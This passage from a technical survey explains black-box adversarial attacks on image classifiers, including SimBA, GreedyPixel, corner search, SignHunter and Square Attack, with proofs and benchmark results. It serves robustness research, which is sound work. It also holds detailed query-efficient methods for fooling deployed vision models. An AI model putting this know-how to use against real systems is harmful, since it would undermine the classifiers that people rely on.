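In the linear model, such a perturbation can fall far short of the worst case. If the weights are random and normally distributed, k accepted pixel steps of size μ reach about 0.8√(k/d) of the maximum for a ball of radius μ√k. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, 625 steps of 0.2 use up the radius of 5 and reach about 5% of the maximum. With a step of about 0.013, the attack could use every direction and reach 80%, but this would take about 226,000 queries. SimBA can still fool real classifiers with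 few queries because a small fraction of the worst-case effect is often enough to cause a misclassification.

### Pixels or waves

The basis can consist of wave patterns instead of pixels. The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, represents an image as a sum of such patterns. Each pattern is a direction, and a step along it changes the whole image. Low-frequency patterns vary slowly across the image.

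Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, found that damaging changes are much more common among low-frequency patterns. They added random noise of a fixed length to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and varied its range of frequencies. The noise caused the most misclassifications when they kept about the lowest eighth of the frequencies along each side of the image, which leaves only 1/64 of the dimensions. Their explanation is that networks probably learn to respond to low frequencies because most of the content of natural images is there.

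Guo and colleagues therefore built a second version of SimBA, SimBA-DCT, which starts with the lowest frequencies and adds higher ones when those run out. They compared the two versions on ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier. In the targeted test, the attacker had to make the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong class.

| | Pixel directions | Low-frequency directions |
|---|---|---|
| Directions that help with one sign or the other | 73% | 98% |
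| Any wrong class: median queries | 944 | 582 |
| Any wrong class: average L2 length | 3.98 | 3.06 |
| Any wrong class: success rate | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| Targeted: median queries | 7,038 | 4,854 |
| Targeted: average queries | 7,899 | 8,824 |

For a linear model, the first row would be 100%, because opposite changes have opposite effects. Low-frequency directions come close to 100%, and they also lower the true-class probability more per step.

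In the targeted setting, the low-frequency version, SimBA-DCT, had not succeeded on about 2.5% of the images after 60,000 queries, while the pixel version had succeeded on all of them. SimBA-DCT is faster on most images but very slow on a few, so it has a better median query count but a worse average.

An experiment by Guo, Frank and Weinberger helps to explain these failures. They restricted a white-box attack to low frequencies, so a lack of gradient information could not cause it to fail. The attack still succeeded on every image when it used only the lowest eighth of the frequencies along each side, though with about 2.5 times the mean squared change. It succeeded on 95.5% of images with the lowest sixteenth and on 56% with the lowest thirty-second. A narrow band makes damaging directions easier to find but may contain no perturbation that is good enough.

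The advantage of the low-frequency version also depends on image size. On CIFAR-10, it needed 353 queries on average, compared with 322 for the pixel version. Small images have far fewer pixel directions, so narrowing the search helps less.

### Steps that SimBA cannot take back

SimBA uses each direction only once, which does no harm on a linear model but can on a real network. Suppose the true-class probability starts at 0.60. Adding the first direction lowers it to 0.58, and adding the second lowers it to 0.50. With the second direction in place, reversing the first might give 0.40, but SimBA never tests this. Later steps cannot undo the first one, because they are all perpendicular to it.

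Andriushchenko and colleagues point out this limit and that each step adds little length to the perturbation. With a step of 0.2, the perturbation has a length of 1 after 25 accepted steps and 2 after 100, so in a ball of radius 5 the search spends much of its time well inside the boundary. This matters when the radius is fixed. They found that SimBA-DCT, with an L2 limit of 5 and 10,000 queries, failed on 12.7% of images on ResNet-50 and 35.5% on Inception v3.

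Another problem is that SimBA lowers the true-class probability, which can fall without any wrong class getting close to first place, since the lost probability may spread over hundreds of classes. Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, call this class drift. They ran SimBA-DCT on 100 ImageNet photographs with an L∞ radius of 8/255 and 10,000 iterations, and it fooled ResNet-50 on 43% of them. They then made one change, which was to pick the leading wrong class after a short initial phase and try to raise its probability. The success rate rose to 70%, but aiming at a random wrong class instead cut it to 14%.

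The basic hill climber's objective largely avoids this drift because it compares the true class with the highest-scoring wrong class at every step. But a better objective does not make every network easy to fool. On two adversarially trained ImageNet networks, SimBA succeeded on only 22–28% of images with or without the change. For most images, the attack either succeeded within 100 iterations or had still not succeeded by the end of the run.

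### Borrowing directions from another network

An attacker who cannot see the target's gradients may have access to those of a surrogate, a different network trained on a similar task. *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (2020) used a surrogate to choose which pixels SimBA should try first. It also alternated these steps with perturbations computed on the surrogate, which made the search less likely to get stuck.

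Lord and colleagues' attack keeps SimBA's plus-or-minus test but takes its directions from the surrogate's gradient, recomputed at the current point. It projects each candidate back into the L2 ball. New directions can overlap with old ones and therefore undo earlier steps. If the gradient doesn't help, the attack tries random combinations of the surrogate's class-score gradients. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, it fooled VGG-16 on 99.9% of images with a median of six queries. Without the fallback, it succeeded on only 58.55%. The L2 radius was about 12.3, far larger than the 5 that Andriushchenko and colleagues used, so the results are not directly comparable.

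### GreedyPixel

*GreedyPixel*, by Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025), goes back to changing single pixels but relies less on the surrogate. The attacker computes the surrogate's gradient, sums its absolute values over each pixel's three colours, and visits the pixels from largest total to smallest. At each pixel, the attacker tries all eight ways of changing red, green and blue by +ε or −ε, using one query to the target for each. The best of the eight replaces the pixel's current change only if it raises the attack objective.

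The attacker uses the surrogate to order the pixels to try, but chooses each change using the target's own scores. A misleading surrogate can therefore waste queries but cannot make the attacker take a step that weakens the attack. After the last pixel, the attacker starts again from the top of the list and can correct early choices, which is not possible in SimBA.

The surrogate helped only modestly in the tests. On ImageNet, with an L∞ radius of 4/255 and 20,000 queries, GreedyPixel fooled ResNet-50 on 60.0% of images with the surrogate's order and 54.9% with a random order, so most of its success came from the search itself. An order computed from the target's own gradient raised the rate much further, to 86.1%.

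Wang and colleagues compared GreedyPixel with two gradient-based attacks: APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size, and AutoAttack, which combines APGD with other attacks. On a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, all three succeeded on every image, and GreedyPixel needed about 2,000 queries on average. They then ran a harder test on three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, giving GreedyPixel 20,000 queries. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

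| Attack | Access | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | white-box | 16.0 | 13.1 | 20.7 |
| AutoAttack | white-box | 16.7 | 14.2 | 21.8 |
| GreedyPixel | black-box | 16.4 | 14.0 | 21.3 |

GreedyPixel did slightly better than APGD and slightly worse than AutoAttack, which it trailed by two to five images out of 1,000 test images on each network. So on small images, searching one coordinate at a time can nearly match strong gradient attacks if the search has enough queries and can revisit its choices.

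Wang and colleagues also state that after one full pass, no change to a single pixel can improve the result. This holds for a linear model but not for networks in general, because a change late in the pass can alter the best choice for a pixel visited earlier. It is guaranteed only once the search completes a full pass without accepting a change. Even then, changing two pixels together might help, as in the two-coordinate example where flipping either coordinate alone lowered the output. The claim that repeated passes approach the global maximum rests on experiments. In one, GreedyPixel reached a higher attack objective than PGD, but the true maximum was unknown.

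Restricting each colour change to +ε or −ε also excludes some perturbations. When Wang and colleagues examined 1,000 adversarial examples from AutoAttack, 70.43% of the changes were at one of these two extremes. This supports concentrating on extreme values, which attacks on the corners of the L∞ ball use exclusively, but almost 30% of the changes were in between.

GreedyPixel's main drawback is the number of queries it needs on large images. At 8 queries per pixel, one pass takes 8,192 queries on a CIFAR-10 image and 401,408 on a 224 by 224 image. A limit of 20,000 queries covers only 2,500 of the larger image's 50,176 pixels, which is why GreedyPixel fooled ResNet-50 on 60.0% of the larger images at that limit. It reached 98.1% with a limit of 100,000 queries and 99.9% with 400,000. AutoAttack, which uses the network's gradients, succeeded on every image in an average of 2.6 seconds, while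 GreedyPixel took 47 seconds at the highest limit.

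## Searching only the corners of the L∞ ball

GreedyPixel tries only changes of +ε or −ε. An earlier attack, presented in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019), relies entirely on this restriction. It searches only the corners of the L∞ ball, so the attacker only has to decide whether to raise or lower each input value by ε.

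### Why the maximum tends to lie at a corner

For a small perturbation δ, the loss is roughly its value at the original image x plus δ·∇ℓ(x). As in the linear model, this sum is largest over the L∞ ball at the corner δ = ε·sign(∇ℓ(x)). The valid pixel range shortens the allowed interval for some pixels, but the best choice for each pixel is still at one end of its interval.

PGD repeats this calculation with a new gradient at every step. If a gradient entry keeps its sign, the corresponding pixel moves in the same direction until it reaches the end of its interval, and stays there. When Moon and colleagues ran PGD to convergence on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with ε = 8/255, most of the changes ended at +ε or −ε. They found similar results on ImageNet.

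This evidence is weaker than it looks, because PGD with a large step size ends at corners whatever the shape of the loss. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, make this point and use a more informative attack. At each step, the Frank-Wolfe attack moves part of the way towards the corner given by the signs of the current gradient. It ends at a weighted average of corners, so an entry reaches +ε or −ε only if its gradient kept the same sign throughout. After 20 steps, the perturbations were almost as long, in L2, as a corner on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks of three architectures, but clearly shorter on normally trained ones. The corner restriction is therefore best supported on adversarially trained networks, where the linear approximation is also best.

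If the attack objective is convex in δ, some corner is always optimal, because a convex function on a line segment is highest at one of the two ends. This covers linear classifiers with any number of classes. The worst case of a nonlinear network may not be at a corner. For example, a network with one input and two ReLU units can compute −|δ − ε/2|, which peaks at 0 when δ = ε/2, while the corners δ = ε and δ = −ε give −ε/2 and −3ε/2.

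Adversarial training can also create failures inside the ball. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, studied networks trained on perturbations from one full-size step of the fast gradient sign method. One such network abruptly lost its robustness to PGD around the thirteenth pass through the training data. After a collapse of this kind, the full-size perturbation no longer fools the network, but a smaller step in the same direction does. A search of only the corners misses that smaller step, although it may find another corner that fools the network.

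### Choosing a set of pixels

Each corner perturbs every pixel by either +ε or −ε, so the set S of pixels that receive +ε identifies the corner. (A "pixel" here means one colour value of one pixel.) Moon and colleagues write F(S) for the loss at that corner and look for the set with the highest F(S). Adding a pixel to S changes its perturbation from −ε to +ε, and removing it does the opposite.

The attacker no longer needs a step size or an estimate of the gradient. However, a CIFAR-10 image has 2^3,072 possible sets, and finding the best one is NP-hard in general. Moon and colleagues therefore turned to a property that makes some set problems easier to approximate.

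### Submodularity and the one-third guarantee

The gain from adding pixel e to a set S is

Δ(e | S) = F(S ∪ {e}) − F(S).

F is submodular if Δ(e | A) ≥ Δ(e | B) whenever B contains A but not e. This means the gain in F from adding a pixel e never increases as the set grows.

Moon and colleagues use a two-pixel example to show that a classifier's loss can violate this. Both pixels start at 0, and ε is 1. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the true class's probability. For their classifier, the loss equals log(1 + e^(x₁ + x₂)).

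| Pixels in S | Perturbed input | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| neither | (−1, −1) | 0.127 |
| one of them | (1, −1) or (−1, 1) | 0.693 |
| both | (1, 1) | 2.127 |

Adding the second pixel to the empty set gains 0.57, but adding it after the first gains 1.43, so returns grow instead of diminishing. The classifier in this example is linear, so the curvature comes entirely from the cross-entropy. If the attacker climbed the difference between the raw scores, each pixel would gain exactly 2 in either order, which satisfies the definition. In a real network, pixels also interact, and changing the loss does not remove those interactions.

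*Maximizing non-monotone submodular functions* (Feige, Mirrokni and Vondrák, 2009) proves the guarantee for submodular functions. Suppose F is submodular and never negative, and a local search has stopped at a set S that no single insertion or deletion can improve. Let V be the set of all pixels and C a set that maximizes F. The proof has three steps.

1. Because returns diminish, no subset or superset of S can beat S. Therefore F(S) ≥ F(S ∩ C) and F(S) ≥ F(S ∪ C).
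2. Submodularity also implies F(A) + F(B) ≥ F(A ∪ B) + F(A ∩ B) for any two sets. With A = S ∪ C and B = V∖S, this gives F(S ∪ C) + F(V∖S) ≥ F(C∖S), after dropping a term that cannot be negative.
3. With A = S ∩ C and B = C∖S, it gives F(S ∩ C) + F(C∖S) ≥ F(C).

Adding these up gives 2F(S) + F(V∖S) ≥ F(C), so F(S) or F(V∖S) is at least a third of the maximum. In an attack, V∖S is the same perturbation with every sign reversed, and checking it takes one query.

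For functions that are only approximately submodular, Moon and colleagues prove

2F(S) + F(V∖S) ≥ F(C) + ξλ.

Here λ is zero for a submodular function and otherwise negative. Its size is the largest amount by which the gain from adding two pixels together exceeds the sum of their separate gains. In the two-pixel example, the separate gains add up to 1.13 and the joint gain is 2, so λ = −0.87. The multiplier ξ depends on how S and C overlap, and it grows with the square of the number of pixels. If they overlap like two random halves of 3,072 pixels, ξ is about 2.4 million. With a worst-case loss of 5, the guarantee then disappears unless λ is within about two millionths of zero. The theorem shows that a slight violation of submodularity weakens the guarantee only slightly, but it probably guarantees nothing for an image classifier.

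Even the exact guarantee, a third of the maximum, is modest. Feige and colleagues show that a random set already reaches a quarter of the maximum on average, and Dobzinski and Mor (2015), in *A Deterministic Algorithm for Maximizing Submodular Functions*, report that a randomised algorithm from 2012 achieves one half, the best possible. A perturbation that reaches a third of the worst loss also may not cause a misclassification. If the worst perturbation gives the true class a probability of 30%, its loss is 1.2, and a perturbation with a third of that loss gives the true class a probability of 67%.

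The evidence for corner search is therefore experimental. Using 100 images and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Moon and colleagues found that local search ended at slightly higher losses than PGD, and that insertion without deletion ended at about the same loss as PGD.

### Insertion, deletion and lazy evaluation

The search alternates between two passes.

1. **Insertion.** The attacker measures the gain of every pixel outside S, with one query each, and sorts them. The attacker then takes the top pixel and measures its gain again with the current S. If the new gain is positive and at least as large as the next one on the list, the pixel joins S. If it is at least as large as the next one but not positive, the pass ends. Otherwise the pixel goes back into the list with its new gain.
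2. **Deletion.** The attacker does the same for the pixels in S, measuring what their removal would gain.

At the end, the attacker compares S with its complement and keeps the better one.

The re-measuring rule, known as lazy evaluation, avoids most of the queries. Suppose after one insertion the list holds stored gains of 0.22 and 0.10 for the next two pixels. The attacker measures the first again and gets 0.15. If returns diminish, the second pixel's gain cannot have risen above 0.10, so the attacker can insert the first without measuring the second again. A plain greedy search would re-measure every remaining pixel after each insertion.

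When returns don't diminish, a stored gain may be too low. In the two-pixel example, the second pixel's stored gain is still 0.57 after its true gain has risen to 1.43. The attacker may then insert pixels in a poor order, or end the pass while a useful one remains. But the loss never falls, because the attacker remeasures each pixel's gain before accepting it. Lazy evaluation thus accepts pixels by the same test as an ordinary hill climber and uses submodularity only to decide what to try next.

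To save queries, Moon and colleagues run each pass only once before moving to smaller blocks. The result may not be a local optimum, so the one-third guarantee would not strictly cover it even if the loss were perfectly submodular. The method of Feige and colleagues could take on the order of n³ log n evaluations to reach a near-optimum, and n³ alone is about 29 billion for a CIFAR-10 image.

### From large blocks to small

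Moon and colleagues start with square blocks whose pixels are all perturbed with the same sign, to avoid beginning with a full pass over single pixels. Neighbouring pixels in natural images tend to be alike, and earlier attacks had already used this to estimate gradients more efficiently.

On CIFAR-10, the first blocks are 4 by 4 pixels, which gives 64 positions in each of three colours, or 192 blocks. After the insertion and deletion passes, each block splits into four, and the new blocks keep its sign. The search continues with 768 blocks and then with 3,072 single pixels. On ImageNet, the perturbation is a 256 by 256 grid stretched to fit the image, and the first blocks are 32 by 32. This also gives 192 blocks, but reaching single pixels takes five splits instead of two.

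The attack also handles the blocks in batches of 64, completing both passes on one batch before moving to the next. Without batches, it would measure all 192 blocks before making its first change. Moon and colleagues treat only the initial block size as adjustable, and starting with blocks of 64 or 128 on ImageNet made little difference to the success rate.

### Comparison with PGD

In 2019 Moon and colleagues compared the corner search with white-box PGD with 20 steps per image. Either attack succeeded if the network predicted any wrong class. The CIFAR-10 network was adversarially trained, and the ImageNet network was an undefended Inception v3. The median counts only successful attacks.

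| Network and radius | Query limit | PGD success | Corner search success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 20,000 | 47.2% | 48.0% | 356 |
| ImageNet, ε = 0.05 | 10,000 | 99.9% | 98.5% | 237 |
| ImageNet, ε = 0.03 | 10,000 | 99.9% | 95.9% | 420 |
| ImageNet, ε = 0.01 | 10,000 | 99.5% | 81.3% | 1,249 |

On CIFAR-10, the corner search was ahead of PGD by eight images in 1,000. That is close to a tie, and PGD ran for only 20 steps, but it is still a good result for an attack without gradients. The query limit of 20,000 helps to explain it. Each stage takes at least one query per block, so the search can finish all three stages in a little over 4,000 queries and then go over the single pixels again.

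On ImageNet, the gap grows from 1.4 to 18.2 percentage points as the radius shrinks. PGD succeeded on 99.5% of images at ε = 0.01, so damaging perturbations existed for nearly all of them, including most of those on which the corner search failed. The search may have run out of queries or stopped at a poor local optimum, or those images may have had no damaging corner.

The most likely explanation is that the attack runs out of queries. At a smaller radius, each sign flip has less effect, so the attacker needs more of the signs to be right, which requires smaller blocks. But the stages down to 8 by 8 blocks take at least 4,032 queries, and the next stage takes at least 12,288 more, so no run can finish that stage within 10,000 queries. In a linear model with unrelated random weights, a perturbation made of 8 by 8 blocks has only about an eighth of the effect of the worst-case perturbation.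 Real gradients are less disordered, but an eighth may well be enough at a radius of 0.05 and too little at 0.01.

Moon and colleagues used the same query limit at every radius, so their results can't settle the question. GreedyPixel provides better evidence because it also uses only +ε and −ε. At a radius of 4/255 (about 0.016), it caused almost every ImageNet image to be misclassified once it had enough queries, so damaging perturbations of this kind existed but took a long search to find.

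Among attacks without access to gradients, the corner search did best at every radius. At ε = 0.01, the gradient-estimating attack from *Prior Convictions* succeeded on 72.4% of images. In a harder test at ε = 0.05, each attack had to produce a particular wrong class and could use 100,000 queries. The corner search succeeded on 99.9% of images, and PGD, now with 200 steps, succeeded on all of them.

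### SignHunter

*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) presents SignHunter, which searches the corners without sorting pixels by gain. From a starting corner, the attacker flips every sign at once, then the first half of the signs, then the second half, then each quarter, and so on down to single values. The attacker keeps a flip if the loss is at least as high as the best so far.

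Each decision takes one query, and the full sequence takes about 2n queries for n input values. By then SignHunter does at least as well as the fast gradient sign method, provided the linear approximation is accurate. Flipping the signs one at a time would achieve the same in n + 1 queries, but halving makes much faster progress when large groups of signs are wrong together. If all the weights are equally large and exactly the second half of the signs is wrong, SignHunter needs three queries in total.

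In 2019 the attack fooled an undefended handwritten-digit network on every test image, with an average of 12 queries. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it cut accuracy to 47.16% with at most 5,000 queries per image. PGD, a gradient attack, cut accuracy slightly further, to 45.71%, with far fewer network evaluations (ten restarts of 20 steps). *Sign Bits Are All You Need for Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2020), the version published a year later, reports an average of 579 queries for an undefended ImageNet network.

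Andriushchenko and colleagues later compared failure rates on Inception v3 at ε = 0.05 with 10,000 queries. Moon's attack failed on 1.5% of images and SignHunter on 1.0%. Square Attack, which can place its squares anywhere instead of on a fixed grid, failed on 0.3%.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly left open whether corners are always enough, but they saw a hint that leaving them can hurt. After about 2n queries, SignHunter starts a new sequence from the current perturbation with steps of ε. Reversing a sign then moves a value from +ε to 0 instead of −ε. On an adversarially trained digit network, the loss dipped each time this happened, and they suspected that leaving the corners was the cause.

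The restriction can make an L2 attack much weaker. The L2 ball has no corners, so SignHunter changes every value by ε/√n, which rules out large changes to a few pixels. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on a digit network trained to resist L∞ perturbations. At an L2 radius of 2.5, the network classified 94.9% of images correctly under SignHunter but only 2.4% under Square Attack.

SignHunter is still in use. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) apply it and five other score-based attacks to the internal representation of an image generator. The resulting changes do not have to stay within an epsilon-ball around the original pixels.

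### Regions taken from the image

*Superpixel Attack* takes its regions from the image, so they can follow the outline of a dog or a patch of sky, whereas Moon's blocks and SignHunter's strips are the same for every image. The work appeared as a preprint in September 2023 and again in December 2025.

The attack first flips the whole image. It then uses SLIC, an existing algorithm that groups pixels by colour and position, to divide the image into at most 4 regions, then 16, then 64, and so on, treating the three colours separately. At each stage it flips the regions in random order. A run of 1,000 queries reaches the stage with up to 256 regions per colour, or roughly 14 by 14 pixels per region on a 224 by 224 image.

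Before settling on this, the researchers compared differently shaped regions on a robust ImageNet network. Regions that were compact and uniform in colour gave the highest success rates. They then ran the attack on 19 ImageNet networks, most of them robust, with 5,000 images and ε = 4/255. The table shows the percentage of images misclassified after 100 and 1,000 queries for three of these networks.

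| Network | Moon and colleagues | SignHunter | Square Attack | Superpixel Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-50 | 33.92 / 72.04 | 50.08 / 80.80 | 47.56 / 84.64 | 47.52 / 87.28 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 48.32 / 56.62 | 50.86 / 52.46 | 49.10 / 56.62 | 53.86 / 59.96 |
| Robust Swin-L | 24.16 / 28.18 | 24.62 / 25.86 | 23.36 / 27.44 | 26.06 / 29.90 |

Across all 19 networks, Superpixel Attack beat the best of its rivals by an average of 1.65 percentage points at 100 queries and 2.10 at 1,000. It fell behind only on the undefended network at 100 queries, where SignHunter was clearly ahead and Square Attack was very slightly ahead. Moon's attack did particularly badly there, probably because 100 queries are not enough to try each of its 192 starting blocks once. SignHunter, by contrast, starts quickly but gains little between 100 and 1,000 queries on the robust networks.

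These percentages include images that the network misclassified before any attack, so they overstate how many errors each search caused. This doesn't affect the differences between attacks, and the two-point lead is small but consistent. However, the comparison includes no gradient attack, so it doesn't show how far any of these searches is from the worst case on the 19 networks.

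## Square Attack: random squares on the boundary of the ball

Square Attack is the basic hill climber with a proposal that Andriushchenko and colleagues designed so that every candidate uses almost the whole radius and differs from the best perturbation so far only in a small part of the image. Its L∞ version visits only corners of the ball, like SignHunter and the search of Moon and colleagues, but it needs no grid, sorting or stored gains. The same design also works in the L2 ball, where SignHunter does badly.

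### The L∞ version

1. **Start.** Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. For each stripe and each colour, draw +ε or −ε at random.
2. **Choose a square.** Take its side length h from a fixed schedule and draw its position at random from all those that fit in the image.
3. **Choose the signs.** For each of the three colours, draw +2ε or −2ε and add it to every pixel in the square.
4. **Clip, query and compare** as in the basic hill climber, then return to step 2.

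The step of 2ε ensures that the candidate is again a corner. A value at −ε moves to +ε, while a value already at +ε moves to 3ε and is clipped back to +ε. The whole square therefore gets one value per colour, regardless of its earlier values. Later squares can overwrite earlier ones, which SimBA's steps cannot do.

For example, a greyscale image has 4 by 4 pixels, and ε = 0.1. The stripes are randomly assigned the signs +, −, − and +, so every row of the perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, −0.1, 0.1), and the attack objective is −0.30. The attacker then randomly picks a 2 by 2 square with a plus sign, covering rows 2 and 3 of the first two columns.

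| Pixel | Original brightness | Perturbation before | After adding 0.2 | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| row 2, column 1 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| row 2, column 2 | 0.96 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| row 3, column 1 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| row 3, column 2 | 0.40 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Only the two pixels in column 2 change. The lower one rises by the full 0.2, but the upper one rises by only 0.14 because its brightness cannot exceed 1. If the objective rises by 0.5 per unit of brightness at the upper pixel and 0.3 at the lower one, the gain is 0.14 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.13. This raises the objective to −0.17, so the attacker keeps the square. A minus sign would have changed the two pixels in column 1 instead.

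Some proposals change nothing. If the perturbation already has a single value per colour channel within the chosen square, the attacker has a one in eight chance of drawing the same three signs again, and the published pseudocode still uses a query to evaluate the unchanged image.

The schedule sets the share of the image that each square covers. On ImageNet, this share starts at 5% and halves at set points during the attack. The side lengths below are for a limit of 10,000 queries and an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

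| From iteration | Share of the image | Side of the square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50 |
| 10 | 2.5% | 35 |
| 50 | 1.25% | 25 |
| 200 | 0.63% | 18 |
| 1,000 | 0.31% | 13 |
| 2,000 | 0.16% | 9 |
| 4,000 | 0.08% | 6 |
| 6,000 | 0.04% | 4 |
| 8,000 | 0.02% | 3 |

Shrinking the squares works like shrinking the step size in an ordinary hill climber. The schedule scales with the query limit, so a run limited to 1,000 queries shrinks its squares faster than a run limited to 10,000. The only setting to choose is the share of the image that the first squares cover, and it has little effect. Andriushchenko and colleagues varied it from 1.25% to 40% on ResNet-50, and the average number of queries stayed below 140.

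Moon and colleagues start with 192 blocks in fixed positions. Square Attack can place a square 50 pixels wide in 30,625 positions in the image, and with eight combinations of signs for each position, there are 245,000 possible proposals. An attacker can't try them all, so the method depends on a fair share of them being useful.

### Moving length around the L2 ball

In the L∞ ball, the attacker can change one square without affecting the rest of the image, but in the L2 ball, a perturbation that already has length ε can grow in one place only if it shrinks in another. Rescaling the whole perturbation after each step weakens the useful parts along with the rest, so Square Attack shrinks it in only one window to make room for the growth.

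1. Draw two square windows of the same size at random positions.
2. Set the perturbation in the second window to zero.
3. In the first window, scale the existing perturbation and a new pattern to length 1 each, then add them.
4. Rescale the first window so that the whole perturbation has length ε.

Suppose ε = 5 on a greyscale image, and the perturbation has length 0.6 in the first window and 0.8 in the second. Squared lengths add up, so the two windows contribute 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 to the total squared length of 25. After the move, the perturbation has length 1 in the first window and 0 in the second, so the total is still 25.

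Earlier clipping to the valid range may have shortened the perturbation, say to 4.9. Its squared length is then 24.01, which leaves 0.99 of the allowed 25 unused. The attacker adds this to the first window, whose new length is √1.99, or about 1.41. With three colours, each receives a third of the unused amount. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that the perturbation's length is always exactly ε before the next clipping.

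The new pattern has a positive half and a negative half, each strongest at its centre. Before rescaling, the size of the change in a window five pixels wide grows from 0.11 at the ends of each half to 0.36 and then 1.36 in the middle. The pattern imitates the L2 perturbations that attacks typically find, which change some pixels a lot and most very little. The attack starts from a 5 by 5 arrangement of such patterns.

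Emptying the second window may remove useful perturbation, so the attacker tests both changes together and keeps them only if the gain in one window outweighs the loss in the other.

### Why squares work

Convolutional networks begin by sliding small filters over the image. An s × s filter multiplies each of its weights by the pixel beneath it and adds up the results. If an attacker changes some pixels, each by at most ε, the filter's output at one position can change by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights over changed pixels. This limit is highest when the whole filter lies over changed pixels.

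The best shape for a given number of changed pixels is therefore the one that fully contains the most filter positions. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that this shape is a square, or as close to a square as the number allows. With 36 pixels and a 3 by 3 filter, a 6 by 6 square contains 16 positions, a 4 by 9 rectangle contains 14, and a 3 by 12 rectangle contains 10. A 2 by 18 strip contains none, and scattered pixels rarely contain any.

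This argument gives only an upper limit, which is reached when each pixel's sign matches the sign of the weight applied to it. Edge-detecting filters often have weights that sum to zero, and such filters respond to a uniform square only at its border, so something else must explain why using one sign per colour channel works well.

Changing a whole square of pixels with the same sign helps because the gradient tends to have similar values at neighbouring pixels. Suppose the gradient is constant over a 50 by 50 square. With a single sign, all 2,500 contributions add up, whereas with independent signs they mostly cancel and leave a total about as large as 40 contributions. This advantage disappears if the gradient changes sign from pixel to pixel.

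Andriushchenko and colleagues tested these choices separately by running variants of the L∞ attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They attacked an undefended ResNet-50 with ε = 0.05 and 10,000 queries.

| Pixels changed in each step | Signs | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scattered | independent | stripes | 401 | 48 |
| scattered | one per colour | stripes | 339 | 53 |
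| square | independent | stripes | 153 | 15 |
| square | one for all colours | stripes | 129 | 18 |
| rectangle | one per colour | stripes | 93 | 16 |
| square | one per colour | random | 91 | 26 |
| square | one per colour | stripes | 73 | 11 |

The two choices reinforce each other. Compared with changing scattered pixels with independent signs, using squares alone makes the attack 2.6 times as fast, using one sign per colour alone makes it 1.2 times as fast, and using both makes it 5.5 times as fast. This fits the gradient argument, because a shared sign helps most when the pixels are neighbours.

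Every variant fooled the network on every image, so on this network and at this radius, the proposal affected only how quickly the climb succeeded. In the L2 ball, it also affected how often the climb succeeded. Giving each pixel in the pattern an independent sign raised the average number of queries from 616 to 1,050 and the failure rate from 0.7% to 3.3%.

The filter argument is only part of the explanation. Dilated convolutions use filters that read pixels spaced apart, so a compact square has no obvious advantage against them. Yet the attack fooled three networks with dilated convolutions on every image, with averages between 48 and 86 queries.

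### What the convergence theorem covers

The theorem that Andriushchenko and colleagues prove for a variant of their attack guarantees that the climb passes through nearly flat points. It places two conditions on the random proposals δ, besides an average of zero. For a step size γ and constants A and B,

the average of ‖δ‖₂² is at most Aγ², and the average of |δ·v| is at least Bγ‖v‖₂ for every direction v.

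The first condition limits the size of the proposals. The second requires them to line up to some extent with any direction the gradient might take. The accept test discards steps that lower the objective, so the average gain per query is at least

(B/2)γ‖∇g‖₂ − (AL/2)γ²,

where L again limits how fast the gradient changes. As in the Stochastic Three Points method, there is a gain proportional to the gradient and a loss from curvature. Over T queries the gains cannot add up to more than the total rise available. With steps proportional to 1/√T, the smallest expected gradient length along the way is therefore at most of the order of 1/√T. Halving this bound takes four times as many queries.

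The theorem does not describe the attack that the paper recommends, for several reasons.

- It requires a smooth objective. Networks with ReLU units have kinks, and so does the attack objective wherever a different wrong class takes the lead.
- It has no ball. With a constraint, the gradient need not be small at the maximum. In a linear model it has the same length everywhere, including at the best corner.
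- Its steps shrink towards zero as the number of queries grows. In the L∞ attack every changed value moves by 2ε, apart from the effect of the valid range, and a square cannot be smaller than one pixel.
- Squares with one sign per colour violate the second condition. If the gradient alternates in sign like a chequerboard, the four contributions in a 2 by 2 square cancel exactly. (The formula printed for this example uses the product of the row and column numbers where it needs their sum.)

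The proof covers a variant that gives every value in the square its own sign. The theorem makes it plausible that this kind of hill climbing does not get stuck where the gradient is nonzero, but the evidence for Square Attack itself comes from experiments.

### Results on ImageNet

The main comparison used 1,000 images, three undefended networks and a limit of 10,000 queries. The table gives the failure rate, followed by the average number of queries in successful attacks.

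| Ball and attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, ε = 0.05: gradient estimation (*Prior Convictions*) | 3.4% / 957 | 1.4% / 727 | 2.0% / 394 |
| L∞, ε = 0.05: SignHunter | 1.0% / 471 | 0.1% / 129 | 0.3% / 95 |
| L∞, ε = 0.05: Square Attack | 0.3% / 197 | 0.0% / 73 | 0.0% / 31 |
| L2, ε = 5: gradient estimation (*Prior Convictions*) | 9.8% / 1,486 | 6.8% / 939 | 10.2% / 511 |
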